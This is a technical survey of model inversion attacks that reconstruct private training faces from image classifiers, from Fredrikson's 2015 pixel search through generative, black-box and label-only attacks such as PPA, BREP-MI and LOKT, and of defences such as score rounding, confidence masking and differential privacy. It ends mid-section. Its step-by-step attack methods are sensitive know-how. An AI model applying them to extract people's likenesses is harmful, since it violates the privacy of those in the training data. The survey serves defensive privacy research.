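# Defences against model inversion attacks on face and image classifiers

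## How a classifier is inverted, and how a defence is judged

A model inversion attack uses a trained classifier to reconstruct what its private training data looked like. The usual example is a face classifier, a neural network that assigns a photograph to one person on a fixed list. The list might be a company's staff, but in most experiments it is several hundred celebrities. The owner trained the network on labelled photographs of those people and keeps the photographs private. The attacker has a person's name and some access to the network, and wants a picture of that person's face. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) likens the attacker to a sketch artist who draws from a model instead of from a witness.

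*Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) dates the first model inversion attack to 2014, when Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues recovered patients' genetic markers from a linear regression model that set doses of the drug warfarin. A year later, the same line of work extended to faces, with an attack that followed the gradients of a small face recogniser. Model inversion produces a likeness of the training data, whereas membership inference, a different attack also abbreviated MIA, reveals only whether a given record was in the training set.

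A classifier can be inverted because its confidence scores change as the image changes. Its last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each person on its list. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A photograph of Anna might score 0.97 for Anna, 0.02 for Bea and 0.01 for everyone else combined. Lengthening the nose slightly would raise or lower Anna's score. Someone who can try many images can therefore keep making changes that raise her score until the classifier is almost certain that an artificial image shows Anna. If the features that raise the score are Anna's own, the image will look like her.

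Inversion normally produces a likeness typical of Anna's photographs rather than a copy of any one of them. Struppek and colleagues do not try to match the style or background of the originals, because a stranger could identify her without those details.

### What the attacker can see

How the attacker raises the score depends on their access to the classifier, and researchers distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's structure and all its parameters. The attacker can then compute gradients, which measure how much, and in which direction, a small change in each input number would move the score. An attacker can get this access through a leak, a theft or a dishonest cloud provider. Struppek and colleagues give the example of a phone that unlocks by face recognition. A thief who has no information about the owner might obtain the model and extract the owner's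 appearance from it.

With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the confidence scores, so the search has to work by trial and error, without gradients. The MIRROR attack keeps a population of candidate images, produces new ones from those with the highest scores, and repeats. Another attack, RLBMI, trains a reinforcement learning agent with the scores as its reward.

Label-only access is narrower still, since the attacker learns only the name of the top-ranked person, but it is enough for an attack. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes two such attacks. BREP-MI, the first to work from labels alone, tests a ring of variations around the current candidate. Variations that lose the target's label show where the decision boundary lies, and the attack steps away from it. Once every variation keeps the label, the attack widens the ring and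 tests again. LOKT collects the classifier's labels for a large set of synthetic images, trains a substitute model on them, and attacks the substitute with white-box methods. *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out that both kinds of black-box attack depend on outputs, whether scores or labels, that change when the input changes slightly.

This suggests defending the model by altering its outputs. The owner can round the scores, hide most of them or add noise before anyone sees them. Such a filter needs no retraining, which is useful because, as Liu and Zhu (2026) note in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, a company that deploys a model it did not train may lack the original data for retraining.

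An output filter does not stop a white-box attacker, because it runs after the network has finished. Someone with the parameters can run the network without the filter, read the exact logits and compute gradients from them. To hinder that attacker, a defender has to change the parameters, which means changing how the network learns. A low attack success rate reported for an output defence therefore holds only if the model never leaks.

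### The generative attack

Adjusting an image's pixels directly to raise a classifier's score for a person fails to produce a recognisable face when the classifier is a deep network. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and nearly all settings of those numbers look like static. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried this older method on three deep face classifiers. It raised the score, and the classifiers assigned its pictures to the intended people, but the pictures were meaningless patterns. They were adversarial examples, inputs that trigger a label without showing what the label stands for.

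Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to let the attacker search only among pictures that look like faces. The attack has two stages.

In the first, the attacker collects public face photographs, for instance from the internet, and uses them to train a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks with opposed tasks. The photographs need no labels and need not show any of the targeted people. The image generator G turns a list of random numbers, the latent code z, into a picture. The discriminator D rates how real a picture looks, and G is trained to produce pictures that D rates highly. Zhang and colleagues added a term that rewards G when two different codes yield pictures that the target classifier's inner layers represent differently. Without this term, many codes might produce faces that the classifier cannot tell apart, which would leave the later search without guidance.

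In the second stage the attacker freezes G and searches for the code ẑ that minimises the sum of two penalties:

L(z) = L_prior(z) + λ · L_id(z), with L_prior(z) = −D(G(z)) and L_id(z) = −log C(G(z)).

C(G(z)) is the target classifier's confidence score for the targeted person. The identity loss L_id is about 4.6 when that score is 0.01 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so minimising it moves the face towards that person. The prior loss L_prior rises when the picture stops looking real, which keeps the search among plausible faces. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 100 and ran the search from five random codes. At each step they generated the picture, computed the loss, passed the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the code, and adjusted the code. They ran 1,500 steps from each start and kept the result with the lowest identity loss. The attack needs white-box access because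 the gradient passes through the classifier.

The test used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. About 30,000 images of 1,000 people served as private training data, and the attacker's public set came from the remaining people. Attack accuracy was the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation classifier, trained on the same 1,000 people, assigned to the person under attack. It was 28% on a VGG16-type network, 44% on a ResNet-152 and 46% on face.evoLVe, then a state-of-the-art face recogniser. The older pixel method scored 0% on all three, while guessing would score 0.1%.

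As a control, the experiment included a generator that drew realistic faces from the public data without using the target classifier, and it also scored 0%. The identities must therefore have come from the classifier, and the public photographs supplied only a general idea of what faces look like. Partial knowledge of the victim helps a great deal. Given a photograph with the centre of the face blocked out, the attack reached 82% against face.evoLVe, compared with 34% when the gap was filled using public data alone.

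The attack also works with poorer public data, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues cut the number of people in the public data from 1,000 to 100, and attack accuracy fell by at most seven points. With public photographs from a different collection, which had more sunglasses in it, accuracy against face.evoLVe dropped from 77% to 56%. Straightening and cropping the faces brought it back up to 70%.

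Most later attacks keep this scheme and improve one part of it. KEDMI trains the generator using the target classifier's scores on public images, and searches for a distribution of codes instead of a single code. VMI also fits a distribution, which yields more varied pictures of the same person. PLG-MI sorts the public images by the label the target classifier gives them and trains a generator that can produce images of a chosen class. LOMMA maximises the raw logit and attacks several imitations of the target classifier together with the original, so the result depends less on the quirks of one network. IF-GMI adjusts the generator's intermediate layers as well as its input code. PPDG-MI retrains the generator on the attack's best reconstructions. AlignMI averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the current picture, which removes parts of the gradient that the generator cannot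 follow. Some recent attacks replace the generator with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in current image generation tools.

The Plug & Play Attack (PPA), by Struppek and colleagues, is the most important attack for the study of defences because researchers have used it as their main benchmark for high-resolution images. PPA replaces the custom generator with StyleGAN2, a publicly available generator already trained on unrelated faces, which it can reuse against any face classifier.

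PPA's second change is to the loss. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, with respect to the target's logit equals the target's score minus 1. It is −0.5 at a score of 0.5 and −0.01 at 0.99, so the search stalls once the classifier becomes confident, often while the face is still wrong. PPA instead measures the distance between output and target in a curved (hyperbolic) space, where distances grow steeply near the edge, so the gradient does not vanish at high scores.

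The third change is to select candidates before and after optimisation. Struppek and colleagues drew 2,000 random codes and, for each person, optimised the 200 with the highest initial scores, applying random crops during optimisation. They then randomly cropped each resulting picture 100 times and kept the 50 pictures whose scores stayed highest, because a misleading picture may score 1.0 uncropped but close to 0 once cropped.

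On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, another celebrity collection, PPA reached an attack accuracy of 88%, against 13% for the attack of Zhang and colleagues. The test favoured PPA a little, because the public faces differed visibly in style from the private ones, a difference PPA was built to handle. Against a ResNeSt-101, a stronger network, the full attack scored 94%. Replacing the hyperbolic loss with cross-entropy lowered this to 76%, and removing the final selection lowered it to 80%. With a generator trained on faces from works of art, PPA still reached 73% against a ResNet-152.

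### Measuring a defence

Attack accuracy is the main measure in almost every study of defences, and a lower value means a stronger defence. Many studies also report top-5 accuracy, which counts a success when the targeted person is among the evaluation classifier's first five guesses. The evaluation classifier must differ from the target classifier, because a reconstruction can exploit oddities of the network it came from, as the pixel attack did. It must also be accurate. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, used Inception-v3-type networks that recognise 96.9% of unseen FaceScrub images and 91.2% of unseen CelebA images. Even an accurate classifier makes mistakes, and *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) shows reconstructions that such a classifier accepted with high confidence although they lack the targeted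 person's features.

A second metric is feature distance. A face recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, taken from one of its last layers, and pictures of the same person get similar lists. Feature distance is the distance between the reconstruction's list and those of the person's real photographs. Zhang and colleagues measured to the average of the person's photographs, while Struppek and colleagues measured to the nearest one, using a ready-made network called FaceNet. A larger distance means a better defence, the opposite of attack accuracy. Struppek and colleagues give a FaceNet baseline of 0.63 for real FaceScrub images, and their attack on a ResNet-152 produced reconstructions at a distance of 0.72.

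Test accuracy is the share of unseen images of the known people that the target classifier labels correctly. It is used to check how much a defence harms the classifier's normal performance, since a classifier that has learned little has little to leak. One defence that Smith and colleagues tested weakens a shortcut connection in the last stage of the network. On CelebA it held attack accuracy to 3.9%, but test accuracy was only 42.8%, against 84.5% for the undefended network.

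The two most common benchmarks are FaceScrub, which covers 530 celebrities, and CelebA, which contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Most studies use only the 1,000 people in CelebA with the most images, who account for 30,038 images.

Attack accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. For PPA against an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, Struppek and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 92.7%, and Smith and colleagues measured 82.3%. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, measured 88.2%. The spread is far wider on CelebA, with 80.6% for Struppek and colleagues and 45.9% for Smith and colleagues. All of these networks had respectable test accuracy, but differences in training runs and attack settings can change attack accuracy this much even without a defence.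 A defence that reduced attack accuracy on CelebA to 40% would have halved the first baseline and lowered the second by six points, so a defended figure means little without the undefended one from the same experiment.

### Why accuracy and leakage seem to go together

A classifier works by linking faces to names, and inversion runs the same link backwards. Zhang and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They defined the predictive power of a model f for a person y as

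U_f(y) = average over y's true faces x of [log p_f(y | x) − log p_f(y)],

where p_f(y | x) is the model's score for y given the face, and p_f(y) is its score when it has no face to look at. U_f(y) thus records how much the face improves the model's prediction. (The full version splits the image into a sensitive part and a part the attacker already has, such as the background, and conditions everything on the latter.)

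The theorem assumes an attacker who knows roughly how faces in general are distributed, p(x), for example from public photographs. The attacker combines p(x) with the model by Bayes' rule to obtain p_f(x | y), a probability for every possible face of y. Success is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p_f(x | y) and the true distribution of y's faces, where smaller is better for the attacker. The theorem states that if one model has at least as much predictive power as another for every person, this divergence is no larger for the first model.

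The proof uses Bayes' rule, log p_f(x | y) = log p_f(y | x) + log p(x) − log p_f(y). The true distribution and log p(x) are the same for both models, so they cancel when the gap for model 2 is subtracted from the gap for model 1. This leaves U_2(y) − U_1(y), which is zero or negative by assumption.

Suppose there are four people with one face each, all equally likely beforehand. Model 1 gives the right person a score of 0.9, model 2 gives 0.6, and both split the rest evenly among the other three people. An attacker who uses Bayes' rule to recover Anna's face will be 90% sure of the correct face with model 1 and 60% sure with model 2. Yet both models have 100% test accuracy, because both always give the right person the highest score.

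Training a network to give the right answers high scores increases its predictive power, so the theorem suggests that defenders will have to give up some accuracy to gain privacy. Zhang and colleagues tested the link between predictive power and vulnerability by varying the number of training images per person and the use of dropout and batch normalisation, two standard training techniques. They found that the attack generally worked better against the more predictive networks.

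The toy case also shows a gap in the argument. Test accuracy measures how many answers are right and predictive power measures how confident they are, so a defence might lower predictive power without lowering accuracy. The theorem also concerns an ideal attacker who considers every possible face, and it measures that attacker's success in probabilities. It does not show whether a real search would produce a picture that a human would recognise.

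Torp and colleagues ran one experiment that fits the expectation and one that does not. In the first, they trained a ResNet-152 on FaceScrub with shuffled names, so that it could only memorise. It learned 99.6% of its training labels but recognised only 0.1% of new images, and it resisted inversion. The FaceNet distance of its reconstructions was 1.249, against 0.768 for the normally trained network. This fits the theorem, since the network had learned no general link between faces and names for an attack to reverse. In the second, they trained a network to rely on patterns that identify people reliably but that the human eye cannot make out, and attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%. When Smith and colleagues tested a network of this kind, its test accuracy was 94.1%, against 94.3% for the undefended one. A defence therefore need not greatly reduce test accuracy, although this network became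 easier to fool with tiny changes to the image.

### Differential privacy

All the measures so far describe what particular attacks achieved. Differential privacy is a guarantee that holds against any attack, including those nobody has invented, and it concerns the training procedure as a whole. That procedure must involve chance. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

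Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Suppose that without a photograph of Anna in the training data, there is a 10% chance that training produces a model an attacker would find suspicious. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so adding the photograph can only move that chance to between 9.0% and 11.1%, and the attacker learns almost nothing. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72 and the range is 3.7% to 27.2%. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148 and the chance can be anywhere from below 0.1% to above 99%, so the guarantee is very weak.

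Most work on neural networks uses a slightly weaker form, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.00001. The standard way to train a network under such a guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

The definition applies to a single record. For a face classifier, a record is normally one photograph, and the CelebA benchmark has about thirty photographs of each person.

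## Rounding the confidence scores: the 2015 face recogniser

The easiest way to filter a classifier's output is to round the confidence scores. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) tried this in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, the paper that brought model inversion to faces. They were concerned with online services where a customer uploads photographs, trains a recogniser and lets other people query it. Such services commonly returned the person's name with a confidence score to many decimal places, and the attack uses that score.

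### The networks and the attack

Fredrikson and colleagues trained three networks, all very small by today's standards, on a face collection from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge. The collection has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Lighting and expression vary, and some people wear glasses in some of the pictures. The researchers trained on seven photographs per person and kept three for checking.

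| Network | Hidden layers | Error rate | Average attack time | Average attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | none | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | one, of 3,000 units | 4.2% | 22 minutes | 3,096 |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | two, of 1,000 and 300 units | 3.3% | 12 minutes | 4,729 |

With 120 photographs held back, those error rates amount to nine, five and four mistakes.

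The attack starts from a black picture, without an image generator or public photographs, and minimises c(x) = 1 − f(x), where f(x) is the network's confidence score for the targeted person. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of c for all 10,304 pixels and shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers c. The search runs for at most 5,000 steps, stops early if 100 steps bring no improvement, and returns the best picture found. For the autoencoder, whose first layer turns a face into a shorter code, the attacker searches among codes instead, and cleans and sharpens the decoded picture after each step.

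Softmax regression is much easier to attack with a pixel-by-pixel search than the deep networks on which Zhang and colleagues saw such a search fail. It has one weight per pixel for each person, so a person's weights, displayed as an image, already form a rough template of what distinguishes that face from the other 39. This is probably why six steps were enough.

Fredrikson and colleagues attacked all 40 names and hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to test whether people could recognise the reconstructions. In each task, a worker saw one reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was not there. The target was among the five in 80% of the tasks. Another 10% showed an ordinary photograph instead of the reconstruction, to check how well workers matched faces in general. Three workers answered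 each task, and each earned eight cents, plus a five-cent bonus for a correct answer.

For the softmax network, 75% of all answers were correct, and workers identified the target in up to 87% of the tasks where the target was present. Guessing among six answers would succeed about 17% of the time. Accuracy was close to 95% among workers who had done at least five tasks and got at least three quarters of them right, but selecting workers by their accuracy raises that figure. Picking one face out of five is also much easier than recognising a stranger in the street.

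The other two networks produced worse images, a faint outline from the perceptron and a blur from the autoencoder, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance. The least accurate of the three networks therefore leaked the most. This does not contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which concerns an ideal attacker, because an attack that follows a gradient through hidden layers is far from ideal.

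### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker without the network's parameters cannot compute the gradient but can estimate it. The attacker brightens one pixel slightly and reads the score, then darkens it slightly and reads the score again. The difference between the scores, divided by the difference in brightness, is the slope for that pixel. Each step of the search takes about two queries per pixel, or roughly 20,600 in total.

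The black-box attack worked well on the softmax network, where it took about a minute to make each picture and the results looked identical to those made with exact gradients. On the other two networks a query took about 0.07 seconds, so one step would take 24 minutes and the perceptron's 3,096 steps would take 52 days. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated 50 to 80 days per face. They tested rounding only on the softmax network, the only one where a black-box attack was practical.

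Suppose the current picture scores 0.412 for Anna, and brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score to 0.4127. The slope is 0.0007 divided by 0.01, or 0.07. If the service rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.05, it reports 0.40 both times and the estimated slope is zero. The estimate is also zero for nearly every other pixel, so the attacker can't tell how to change the picture. Finer rounding distorts the slope instead of hiding it. With a step of 0.005, the service reports 0.410 and then 0.415, which makes the slope look like 0.5, about seven times too steep. A larger change to the picture can still show up in the reported score under the coarse rounding. If it raises Anna's score to 0.43, the service reports 0.45.

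### What rounding achieved, and what it cost

Fredrikson and colleagues tried rounding steps of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no picture at all. With 40 people, the average score is 0.025, which rounds to zero at a step of 0.1, so a search that starts from a black picture probably had no slope to follow from the beginning. The only evidence is the reconstructed pictures. The team did not repeat the test with workers, so there is no success rate for any rounding step.

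They also did not measure how much less useful rounding makes the service to its users. They claim protection "with negligible degradation to utility" in the paper's summary, but the only measurement supporting this is for a different defence on a different kind of model. They trained decision trees on a survey that included a question about infidelity, and varied when the training procedure considered that question. Considering it first produced the most accurate tree and left the attack only 1% better than baseline guessing.

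Rounding a face recogniser's scores does not reduce its test accuracy if the service picks the top name before rounding, but it does make the scores less useful to clients. As Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking High Confidence*, Amazon recommends a confidence threshold of at least 99 out of 100 when police use its face-comparison service. Clients could not apply such a threshold if the service rounded to steps of 0.05, because it would report every score above 0.975 as 1.00.

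Fredrikson and colleagues called their defences preliminary and wrote that they had not tested whether an attacker could adapt to them. They also saw no obvious way to degrade the gradients available to a white-box attacker without making the model worse.

### Attacks that do not need fine gradients

By 2015, an attack adapted to rounded scores was already eleven years old. In 2001 the BioAPI consortium, which wrote a specification for biometric software, recommended rounding to stop attackers from rebuilding faces by trial and error. Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, got around this defence. His target was a commercial face matcher, which compares a submitted picture with one person's stored record, rather than a classifier with a fixed list of people.

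The attacker moves the true score to just below a rounding boundary. He improves one quarter of the picture at a time, first adding just enough noise to the opposite quarter to lower the reported score by one level. In the example above, noise would lower Anna's true score from 0.412 to 0.3746, which the service reports as 0.35. If the small improvement still adds 0.0007, the true score rises to 0.3753 and the service reports 0.40. The attacker sees the change, keeps the improvement and removes the noise.

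Adler ran this on five people at three levels of rounding. Each run took about two hours and 135,000 comparisons on a desktop computer of the time. He converted match scores into the probability that two pictures show the same person. In a typical run, that probability rose from 23% to 99.8% with practically no rounding and to 97.8% with the coarsest. The coarsest rounding did have some effect, since the finished picture would not have passed a system set to let in 1% of impostors.

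Mansourifar and Shi (2020), in *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack*, responded directly to the 2015 defence with an attack that makes changes too big for rounding to hide. It uses parts from a free police-sketch program: one head, 100 pairs of eyes, 73 mouths, 34 noses, 50 pairs of eyebrows, 25 hairstyles, 10 pairs of glasses and 10 moustaches, which combine into about 31 billion faces. The attack starts with a random combination, swaps parts at random, and keeps a new face if the confidence score goes up. Swapping a whole nose can change the score much more than brightening a pixel.

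They ran the search against Betaface, an online service that compares faces and searches a collection of more than 40,000 celebrity photographs. The best score rose markedly from one iteration to the next, and they inferred from the size of these gains that rounding could not stop the search, but they report no run at a stated rounding step. They also cite a theorem that random search finds the best score with probability approaching 1, but it sets no useful limit on the number of queries. With rounded scores, it guarantees only that the search finds some face with the highest rounded score.

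Their evidence that the reconstructed faces resemble the targets is thin. They had Betaface describe three targets and their reconstructions by 17 traits, such as age, baldness and glasses, and found 12, 9 and 15 matches. But the traits are so common that two of the targets match each other on 14, and the reconstruction of one of these men matches both of them on 15. The argument against rounding is sound, but this experiment does not show that the attack recovers a particular person's face.

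Mansourifar and Shi also proposed a countermeasure, Face Detection Score Filtering. Face detection software scores how face-like a picture is, and composites tend to score lower than photographs. The service compares the score of a submitted picture with those of six random photographs of real people. If the picture ranks too low, the service treats it as a composite and reports 100% confidence, which misdirects the attacker's search. In their tests, the resulting faces were much less like the targets. The filter would be dangerous on a door that unlocks at high confidence, because a crude sketch would open it. Mansourifar and Shi don't report how often a genuine photograph sets off the filter, and an image generator that draws realistic faces would probably pass it.

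*Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting* (Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos, 2023) provides better evidence for search without gradients, and comes close to repeating the 2015 experiment. It used the same 40 people, the same split of seven and three photographs, and the same kind of matching test, this time with 22 participants. The target was a stronger, convolutional network with 99.4% test accuracy. The attacker trains a generator on CelebA to draw a face from 20 numbers, then adjusts those numbers to raise the confidence score.

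Participants gave the right answer 73% of the time overall and identified the target in up to 78% of cases, close to the 75% and 87% that Fredrikson and colleagues had reached with full access to a simpler network. The most efficient search took 230 queries per person, about a ninetieth of the number needed to estimate one gradient in 2015. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (2023) reports that the RLBMI attack, using only confidence scores, beat the white-box KEDMI attack on two deeper face recognisers.

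Dionysiou and colleagues did not round the scores. But a score rounded to steps of 0.05 can still take 21 values, and changing one of 20 numbers that describe a whole face can easily move the score from one value to the next. Rounding would probably slow such a search and make its last refinements harder, but not stop it.

Liu and Zhu point out that an attack can fail either because the output contains less information or because the search cannot use the information that is there. They studied rounding inside the network, where owners store weights and intermediate results at low precision to save memory. On palm-print classifiers converted to 8-bit numbers, the white-box PLG-MI attack received a gradient of zero or none at all. The reinforcement learning attack, which needs no gradient, still succeeded for 26% of targets on their 4-bit version of such a classifier, against 54% at full precision.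 The classifier's test accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.6%. Low precision therefore removed some of what the attacker could use, but much less than the loss of the gradient would suggest.

Kim and colleagues attacked Amazon's face-comparison service without searching. They submitted 100 fixed faces, treated the 100 scores as measurements of how far the unknown face lies from each, and solved for its position. The resulting pictures passed as the enrolled person 92.8% of the time at the threshold of 99. They look unlike the target to a human, so the attack is impersonation rather than inversion. Rounding would add an error to each measurement, but nobody has tested how much error the method tolerates. Kim and colleagues write that the direct defence is to hide the score. This fails against insiders, such as a developer at the service who can read the raw responses.

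## Releasing only the top scores or only the label

An owner who does not trust rounding can withhold some or all of the scores. A service that recognises 530 people might release the ten largest scores, only the largest, or only the name that goes with it. Researchers call this confidence masking.

As with rounding, test accuracy stays the same but clients lose information. Suppose a blurred photograph scores 0.41 for Anna and 0.39 for Bea. A client who sees both scores can tell it is nearly a tie and check both women. With only the top score, the client can still tell that the match is weak and reject it. But a client who sees only the label "Anna" cannot tell this photograph from one that scored 0.99. The problem is worse when the photograph shows a stranger, because a classifier with a fixed list has to name someone on it, and a low score is often the only warning. The owner could return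 "no match" for scores below a threshold, but every client would then have to accept the same threshold, whether they run a door lock or a photo album.

### Turning scores back into faces

Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, trained a second network to reconstruct faces from a face classifier's scores. The classifier recognised 530 people from FaceScrub with 85.7% test accuracy. They ran it on 195,727 CelebA photographs, leaving out every celebrity who also appears in FaceScrub, and recorded the scores. None of the people in these photographs is among the 530, but the classifier still scores a stranger's face, perhaps giving 0.3 to a man with a similar jaw and 0.1 to a woman with similar eyes. The second network, called an inversion network, learned to reconstruct each photograph from its scores by minimising the squared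 difference between the reconstruction and the original. Once trained, it produces a face in a single pass, without gradients or a search.

The inversion network has to be trained on public pictures of faces. When Yang and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of aeroplanes, frogs and other everyday things, it reconstructed faces poorly.

If the service releases only the largest m scores, the attacker fills in zeros for the rest. With m = 2, the vector (0.60, 0.05, 0.06, 0.20, 0.09) becomes (0.60, 0, 0, 0.20, 0). An inversion network trained only on full vectors produces meaningless images from such truncated vectors. Yang and colleagues solved this by truncating the public photographs' scores in the same way before training. They compared reconstructions from 10, 50, 100 and all 530 scores. The faces remained recognisable at every level but became more generic as the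 number of scores fell. For one photograph taken from the side, the network drew a frontal face from 10 or 50 scores and needed 100 to show the head turned. The evidence consists only of printed pictures, with no success rate or test with human judges.

That example concerns a photograph that a user submitted to the service. The attacker has obtained its scores, perhaps because the user posted them online. Hiding the scores protects such a user. Liu and Zhu point out that reconstructing a particular input requires its score vector or the network's internal features, and a label-only service provides neither.

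For people in the training data, however, the attacker can make up a score vector. Yang and colleagues trained the inversion network on only the top name and its score for each public photograph, then gave it a vector with a 1 for the targeted person and zeros for everyone else. The network produced human-looking frontal faces with plausible eyes, noses and beards, while the 2015 pixel search produced nothing recognisable on the same classifier.

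Inversion networks of this kind did much worse in a later test. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used one against a classifier of 1,000 people from CelebA, and an evaluation classifier matched only 1.7% of the generated images to the right person. On FaceScrub the figure was 0.5%. The images probably showed a believable face with a few correct traits, which is not enough to identify anyone.

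### Searching with labels alone

Kahla and colleagues' own attack is BREP-MI, the label-only search that steps away from the decision boundary. It assumes that a picture deep inside the region the classifier calls "Anna" is more typical of her than a picture near the edge. The attacker feeds random codes to an image generator until the classifier labels one of the resulting pictures "Anna". This first picture is almost never a good likeness. The attacker then tests 32 codes that all lie at a distance R from the current code z, in random directions u₁ to u₃₂, and computes

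direction = (1/32) · Σ s(z + R·uₙ)·uₙ,

where s is 0 if the picture keeps Anna's label and −1 if it loses it. Take a code of only two numbers and four probes, one each up, down, left and right. If only the left probe loses the label, the sum is minus one quarter of "left", so the attacker moves right, away from the boundary.

If a step leaves Anna's region, the attacker undoes it and draws new probes. When all 32 probes keep the label, the attacker increases the radius R by 30%. The search ends after 1,000 unsuccessful rounds at one radius, and the attacker keeps the centre of the largest sphere that fitted.

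Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier this direction approaches the true gradient as R grows. For a deep network the error bound contains an extra term that eventually grows with R, so there should be a best radius, and accuracy did peak in the experiment. Attack accuracy was 23% among targets whose sphere reached a radius of 2, 80% among those that reached 12.6, and 70% among those that reached 16.3. An attacker cannot locate the peak without photographs of the target, but this matters little because only a fifth of the targets reached 16.3.

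Kahla and colleagues attacked a face.evoLVe network trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, targeting 300 of them. Their label-only attack, BREP-MI, reached an accuracy of 75.7%, against 82% for the white-box KEDMI attack and 32% for the original white-box generative attack. On 50 people from PubFig83, a collection of public figures, BREP-MI reached 66% and KEDMI 62%, and on 200 people from FaceScrub they reached 36% and 48%. The only score-based rival, the inversion network, reached 1.7%. Scores are at least as useful as labels, since anyone who has the scores can read off the label, so this low figure shows that the rival was weak.

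The number of queries the attack needs is less clear. Kahla and colleagues report 10,000 to 16,000 per person. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) reports 18 million for the same attack on 300 people, or 60,000 each. The stopping rule probably explains most of the gap, because after the attack has found its best picture it runs 1,000 more failed rounds of 32 probes, using 32,000 queries that a sensible attacker would reduce by stopping earlier.

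### Copying the classifier

Other attacks use the labels to estimate the hidden scores or to train an image generator. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use the classifier's error rate to estimate how far a set of images typically lies from the decision boundary. They convert that distance into artificial score vectors and train an inversion network on them. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) describes a diffusion model trained on public images and the labels the classifier gives them. The attacker can then generate a picture from Anna's label without a search.

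LOKT, the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, copies the classifier itself. The obvious method, training a substitute on public photographs labelled by the target classifier, worked badly. A KEDMI attack on such a substitute had an attack accuracy of 5.9%, because some of the people the classifier identifies resemble hardly any of the public faces, so the substitute learns almost nothing about them.

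LOKT makes its own training pictures instead. A generator receives a random code and a requested name, and draws a face. The target classifier labels the face, and the substitute learns from that label, whether or not it matches the request. The attacker can use the substitute's gradients, unlike the target's, to train the generator to draw faces that the target labels with the requested name. At first the target's label almost never matches the requested name, but matches become more common as training goes on, and people who were missing from the public photographs begin to appear. The same KEDMI attack reached 42.1% when run on this substitute. Nguyen and colleagues then generated 500 pictures per person, had the target classifier label them, trained three larger networks on them, and attacked all three together with the stronger PLG-MI method.

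A copy trained only on the target model's labels can still give good likenesses higher scores than poor ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is because networks learn common patterns first, so the copy soon gives high scores to typical faces of a person, and these mostly score high on the target too. In their test, pictures that scored above 0.9 on the copy seldom scored low on the target.

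LOKT was compared with BREP-MI and with a PLG-MI attack that has full access to the target model, which was a face.evoLVe network in every case. FFHQ is a varied collection of 70,000 face photographs.

| Private faces | Public faces | BREP-MI (labels) | LOKT (labels) | PLG-MI (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 73.9% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 43.0% | 62.1% | 95.0% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 40.2% | 58.6% | 92.5% |
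| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 37.3% | 53.7% | 89.1% |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 55.6% | 80.0% | 99.6% |

In the first row, hiding the scores and the parameters appears to achieve almost nothing, but this is the easiest case for the attacker, whose public photographs come from the same large collection as the private ones. With a different public collection, or with FaceScrub's smaller one, the label-only attacker is about 33 to 35 points behind the white-box attacker, though more than half of its reconstructions still succeed.

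LOKT also uses fewer queries, about 12.7 million in total. The attacker uses them to build a copy of the classifier that covers all 1,000 people on the list, so targeting everyone takes about 12,700 queries per person. Targeting only one person, such as Anna, still takes all 12.7 million.

### Holding the label constant around each query

*Robust Privacy* describes a defence meant to remove the label flips on which BREP-MI depends. It uses randomised smoothing, a technique for making classifiers harder to fool. The service makes N copies of each submitted image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies and releases the most common label.

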